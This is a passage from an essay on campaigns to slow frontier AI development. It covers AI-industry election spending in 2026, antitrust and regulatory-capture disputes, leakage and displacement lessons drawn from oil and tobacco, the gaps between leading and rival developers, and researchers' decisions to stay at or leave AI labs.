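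Unlike the oil industry, the AI industry funded both sides of the fight. Public First, a rival network with substantial backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores. The defeat might still discourage other legislators from writing AI laws,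 though that effect is harder to measure than votes.

The industry then became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for Senate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7% (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

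Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. AI super PACs spent $79 million in all, and some of the defeats of candidates they supported can be explained more simply by a bad year for Republicans than by a backlash against the super PACs. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First the Republican, and the Democrat won. In Montana's 1st, Leading the Future supported a Republican, who conceded. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Rhett Marques, a Republican, lost in Alabama's 2nd district after Public First had spent $960,000 supporting him in his primary.

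Even so, Andrews evidently thought that a link to data centres would hurt Graham, and Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent. If the industry fears that its endorsement will backfire, it has already lost some legitimacy.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he also called Amodei's November proposals for binding legislation "regulatory capture". On this view, a leading company exaggerates the danger of AI so that governments will pass rules that only leading companies can afford to follow.

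The accusation is effective because it appeals to the campaigners' own distrust of big business. Someone who thinks AI companies are greedy can easily believe that they ask for regulation out of greed. The accusation is sometimes true, since established companies in many industries have supported rules that burdened smaller rivals.

The argument that safety rules protect leading companies fits frontier AI poorly for two reasons. The main state safety laws apply only to the largest developers, so they burden Anthropic but not small start-ups. And if such rules protected the leading companies, OpenAI's president would have little reason to fund a campaign against them. Sacks could reply that the rules would favour Anthropic over OpenAI, or would stop start-ups from growing. Legislators could test that reply by asking who would have to comply and what it would cost, without settling anyone's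 motives.

### The suit against slowing down

On 18 September 2026, after several AI leaders had publicly supported slowing down, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The theory resembles the states' case against BlackRock. Competitors who agree to produce less usually harm their customers, and subscribers who expect better models every few months would have to wait longer for them.

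To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Executives who praise the same idea in public may each have decided to do so independently, and as of late 2026 their companies were still releasing new models quickly. No evidence links the suit to opponents of AI regulation, so it may not be part of a counter-campaign. But it could still have the effect of one, because a company that doesn't want to slow down can now say that its lawyers won't allow it.

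Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety, while Altman said companies need not wait for one to work on safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The collapse of the insurers' alliance suggests that campaigners should not rely on voluntary agreements between AI companies, since a credible legal threat might end one within weeks. A law would be more durable because companies that obey a limit set by Congress are not conspiring. American antitrust law also generally lets competitors jointly ask the government for such a limit.

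### When counter-campaigns succeed

Tobacco companies had money, lobbyists and loyal politicians from tobacco-growing states, and they defeated some legislation, including the national tobacco bill in 1998. But neither party's voters came to see defending cigarettes as part of their identity. Republican and Democratic attorneys general both sued the companies, and states run by both parties banned indoor smoking.

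The oil industry's defenders had the backing of the Republican Party. Republican voters were already more sceptical of climate policy, and many lived in places where oil, gas or coal provided good jobs. Once Republican politicians treated ESG as an attack on those voters, state governments could use their pension funds, contracts and attorneys general to support the industry, and no smokers' rights group ever had comparable help.

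So far, concern about AI looks bipartisan among voters, as it was with tobacco, but politicians seem to divide by party, as they do over oil. Majorities in both parties say AI is developing too fast. In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) reports that congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, on *Newsweek*'s scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' records on other AI issues were more mixed. Rouhandeh attributes congressional Republicans' support for AI partly to the Trump administration, which has made the industry central to its economic programme.

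Voters often adopt their party's position on subjects they haven't thought about much, so Republican politicians could pull their voters towards the AI industry. That may be harder than it was with oil, because few Republican towns depend on AI companies for jobs and many are fighting data centres. Democrats could also cause a partisan split by making hostility to AI a party cause, which would give Republicans a reason to defend the industry. AI campaigners therefore have a strong reason to keep prominent conservatives on their side. A state law that punished banks or insurers for refusing to deal with AI companies would be an early sign that campaigners were losing conservative support.

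## Displacement to less scrupulous owners and countries

A campaign that survives such counter-attacks may still only move an industry's work to people who care less about the harm it does. An oil company under public pressure can sell its wells to a private buyer. A cigarette maker that loses customers in California can look for new ones in Indonesia. And the employees most troubled by a company's conduct may be the first to quit, leaving less troubled colleagues in charge.

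### Leakage

Economists measure displacement as leakage, the share of a cut in one place that growth elsewhere cancels:

leakage = growth elsewhere that the cut causes ÷ the cut here

Suppose a country closes wells that produce 100,000 barrels of oil a day. The price rises slightly, so producers in other countries pump 60,000 more barrels a day. Leakage is 60,000 ÷ 100,000, or 60%, and the world burns 40,000 fewer barrels a day.

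The result is worse if the replacement oil is dirtier. If the other producers cause 1.5 times as much pollution per barrel, their 60,000 barrels pollute as much as 90,000 of the old ones, so leakage measured in pollution is 90%. If they cause more than about 1.67 times as much per barrel, closing the wells would increase total pollution. That is unlikely for carbon dioxide, most of which comes from burning the oil, but quite possible for spills and smoke around the wells.

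### Oil wells and coal mines that change hands

When a company sells an oil field instead of closing it, production may not fall. *Transferred Emissions* (2022), a study by the Environmental Defense Fund, examined about 3,000 oil and gas deals from 2017 to 2021. Sales by listed companies to private ones outnumbered sales in the other direction by 64%. Private companies usually publish less about their pollution, so outsiders find it harder to track after such a sale.

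After Shell and its partners sold their stakes in the Umuechem field in Nigeria in 2021, satellites detected a surge in flaring, the burning of unwanted gas. This case alone is weak evidence that the sale caused the surge, since a broken pipeline can also cause flaring. But in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu found a similar pattern among American industrial plants. Companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to companies under less pressure. Pollution did not fall after the sales, although the sellers' ESG ratings improved.

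Private owners are not always worse. Aymeric Bellon found in *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* that private equity owners in the American oil and gas industry reduced pollution on average, but the effect depended on how much legal liability they faced. Laws that apply to a well regardless of who owns it can therefore prevent some of the damage.

A new owner may also expand the business. In 2021 the mining company Anglo American spun off its South African coal mines as Thungela. Two years later Thungela bought a majority stake in an Australian coal mine.

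But displacement requires a buyer with enough money, and stigmatized companies pay more to borrow. In 2022 the mining company BHP stopped trying to sell its Mt Arthur coal mine in Australia because it had received no acceptable offer, and decided to close the mine in 2030. Governments can also block sales. In October 2024 Nigeria's regulator blocked Shell's sale of its onshore oil business to a local consortium, though the government approved the deal two months later.

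### Cigarettes in new markets

Between 1985 and 1996, annual cigarette consumption in the United States fell from roughly 590 billion to 490 billion, while annual exports rose from about 60 billion to 240 billion. Dividing the rise in exports by the fall in consumption gives leakage of 180%, which would mean the American anti-smoking movement did great harm to the rest of the world.

That calculation is wrong because the fall in American smoking did not cause most of the growth in exports. Cigarette makers can make as many cigarettes as they can sell, so they would have wanted customers in Asia even if no American had quit. Many of the customers they gained there had previously smoked local brands.

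The companies did create some new demand. Between 1985 and 1990 the US government used the threat of trade sanctions to open Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand to American cigarettes. The economists Frank Chaloupka and Adit Laixuthai estimated that by 1991 people in those markets smoked nearly 10% more than they would have if the markets had stayed closed. Falling sales at home probably made the companies lobby harder for the government's help, and that part of the growth counts as leakage.

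About 80% of the world's tobacco users live in low- and middle-income countries. In 2005, Philip Morris International bought one of the largest cigarette makers in Indonesia, which has never joined the tobacco treaty. Most poorer countries have joined, so the companies face demands for similar rules in most countries they could move to. When Uruguay required larger health warnings, Philip Morris brought a claim against it under an investment treaty and lost in 2016. The WHO estimates that the number of tobacco users worldwide fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, even though the population grew by about two billion.

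### Companies without their doubters

There is less evidence about what happens when conscientious people leave a disgraced company. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski found that chief executives in the tobacco, alcohol and gambling industries earn more than similar executives elsewhere, which suggests that these companies can replace people who object by paying more. New executives can also change a company's direction, as when tobacco executives took over at Philip Morris after it dropped its plan to separate its food and tobacco businesses.

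People who leave an industry can also damage it from outside. In 1984 Philip Morris closed the laboratory where the psychologist Victor DeNoble had shown that rats would work for doses of nicotine. Ten years later he described the research to Congress. He had little power while he worked at the company, but his testimony helped the case for regulating cigarettes as a drug.

### Handing the lead to a careless developer

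Shame most affects people who want to be good. Opponents of an AI campaign can therefore object that it would slow the most careful developer and hand the lead to a careless or foreign one. The strength of this objection depends partly on how far behind the other developers are.

If campaigners persuaded only Anthropic to stop, they would gain hardly any time, because OpenAI and Google have models of similar ability. If all three stopped, the lead might pass to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards users can remove. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers of closed models may have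 reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real gaps could be larger.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at cybersecurity, where the gap is roughly how long defenders have to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them.

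China is much further behind in computing power than in benchmark scores. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on Huawei's buildings in Inner Mongolia. From that count they estimated how much power the computers could use and how many chips that would run, which came to the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site therefore has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American data center, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

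A shortage of chips limits displacement in AI much as a shortage of money limits it in coal. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, unlike pornography, which people keep making despite the stigma because it needs only a camera and a few willing people. But some displacement could still happen through prices, as it can with oil. If stigma led American companies to buy fewer chips, the price would fall and other developers could afford more. How many of those chips went to China would depend on export controls.

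### Why time matters more than output

For climate change, leakage is a sensible measure because every barrel burned adds to the damage. The danger of superintelligence depends more on when somebody first builds it, so the useful measure is how long a campaign delays that.

The two measures can give opposite results. If four of five equally advanced developers stop and none of their work moves elsewhere, frontier training falls by 80% with no leakage. But if the fifth developer continues at the same speed, superintelligence arrives on the same day as it would have otherwise.

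Now suppose the leading developer would build superintelligence in 24 months and its only rival is three months behind. If the leader stops and the rival takes all its customers, leakage in sales is 100%, but superintelligence still arrives three months later than it would have.

The world would gain more time if the rival had been relying on the leader. A follower can study a leader's published research, hire its staff and see which ideas work before paying to try them. It can also distill the leader's models, which means training its own on their output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found that developers were using increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. If losing the leader cut the rival's speed by a third, its remaining 27 months of work would take 40.5 months, and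 the world would gain 16.5 months instead of three.

Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, similarly argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a great deal and is relatively easy to prevent. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

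A follower would not slow down immediately. It could keep learning from the leader's existing models until it caught up with them, and it might speed up if it also gained the leader's investors and staff. Nobody has measured how much followers depend on leaders, so the 16.5 months only illustrates how much that dependence could matter.

Delaying the leading developer also helps less if a more careless one takes the lead. Suppose the leader's superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's a 30% chance. Stopping the leader reduces the danger only if people use the extra months to bring the rival's risk below 20%, through better safety research or a law that binds the rival too. A campaign that shames one company and does nothing with the delay could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

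*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that the fear of worse rivals has made the race faster. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before writing the letter. Zarkesh writes that the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. In Zarkesh's view, this put pressure on OpenAI and Google, gave Chinese developers better models to distil, and made Anthropic too suspicious of others to cooperate well.

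If Zarkesh is right, a careful developer is partly responsible for the gap between itself and its careless rivals, because they would have been slower without that developer. But this is a former insider's judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to test. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run.

### Staying or leaving

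On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he considered their safety work inadequate but did not call it fake. He thought his colleagues carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

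Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, but he stayed at Anthropic.

A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked others to follow Coxon. He granted that staying has real advantages, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also said he had spent years playing down the dangers of his own research because he loved the work.

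Bengio rejects the argument that the United States must beat China, or that one company must beat another, because he thinks none of them is ready to build superintelligence safely. This is a good answer to the claim that a particular company can be trusted to win, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that some companies would be worse than others. Bengio can also offer jobs through LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build safer AI with more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments.

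People who stay at AI companies worry most about who would replace them. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who feel they must choose between making way for less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. Other people join for the influence. Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). If he had refused, somebody else would presumably have done that work, perhaps with less care.

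The replacement argument is stronger for some jobs than others. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. If his successor is less worried but does the same work, little changes, and if the successor is less skilled, the company slows down slightly. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may keep its speed and lose someone who would have noticed a problem. Yet Bengio addresses his appeal to the people who care most about safety. He would have a better case if he urged them to leave jobs that make models more powerful, and to leave safety jobs only when managers ignore their findings.

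The effect of leaving an AI company also depends on where people go next. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. It became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals, so their departure may have sped up the AI race. Benton instead joined METR to make AI companies' work more visible to the public. Someone at METR can criticize several developers without helping any of them build a stronger model.

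A resignation can also influence people outside the company. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But later resignations will probably attract less attention, while each one still removes somebody with doubts from the company, so staff who leave one at a time may use up their influence quickly.

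Employees would have more leverage if they acted together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The board gave in within days. The threat worked partly because Microsoft had offered to hire them, so the board could not have stopped their work by letting them go. Employees who wanted to slow the race would instead have to threaten to stop the work altogether, and they would have to turn down job offers from rivals.
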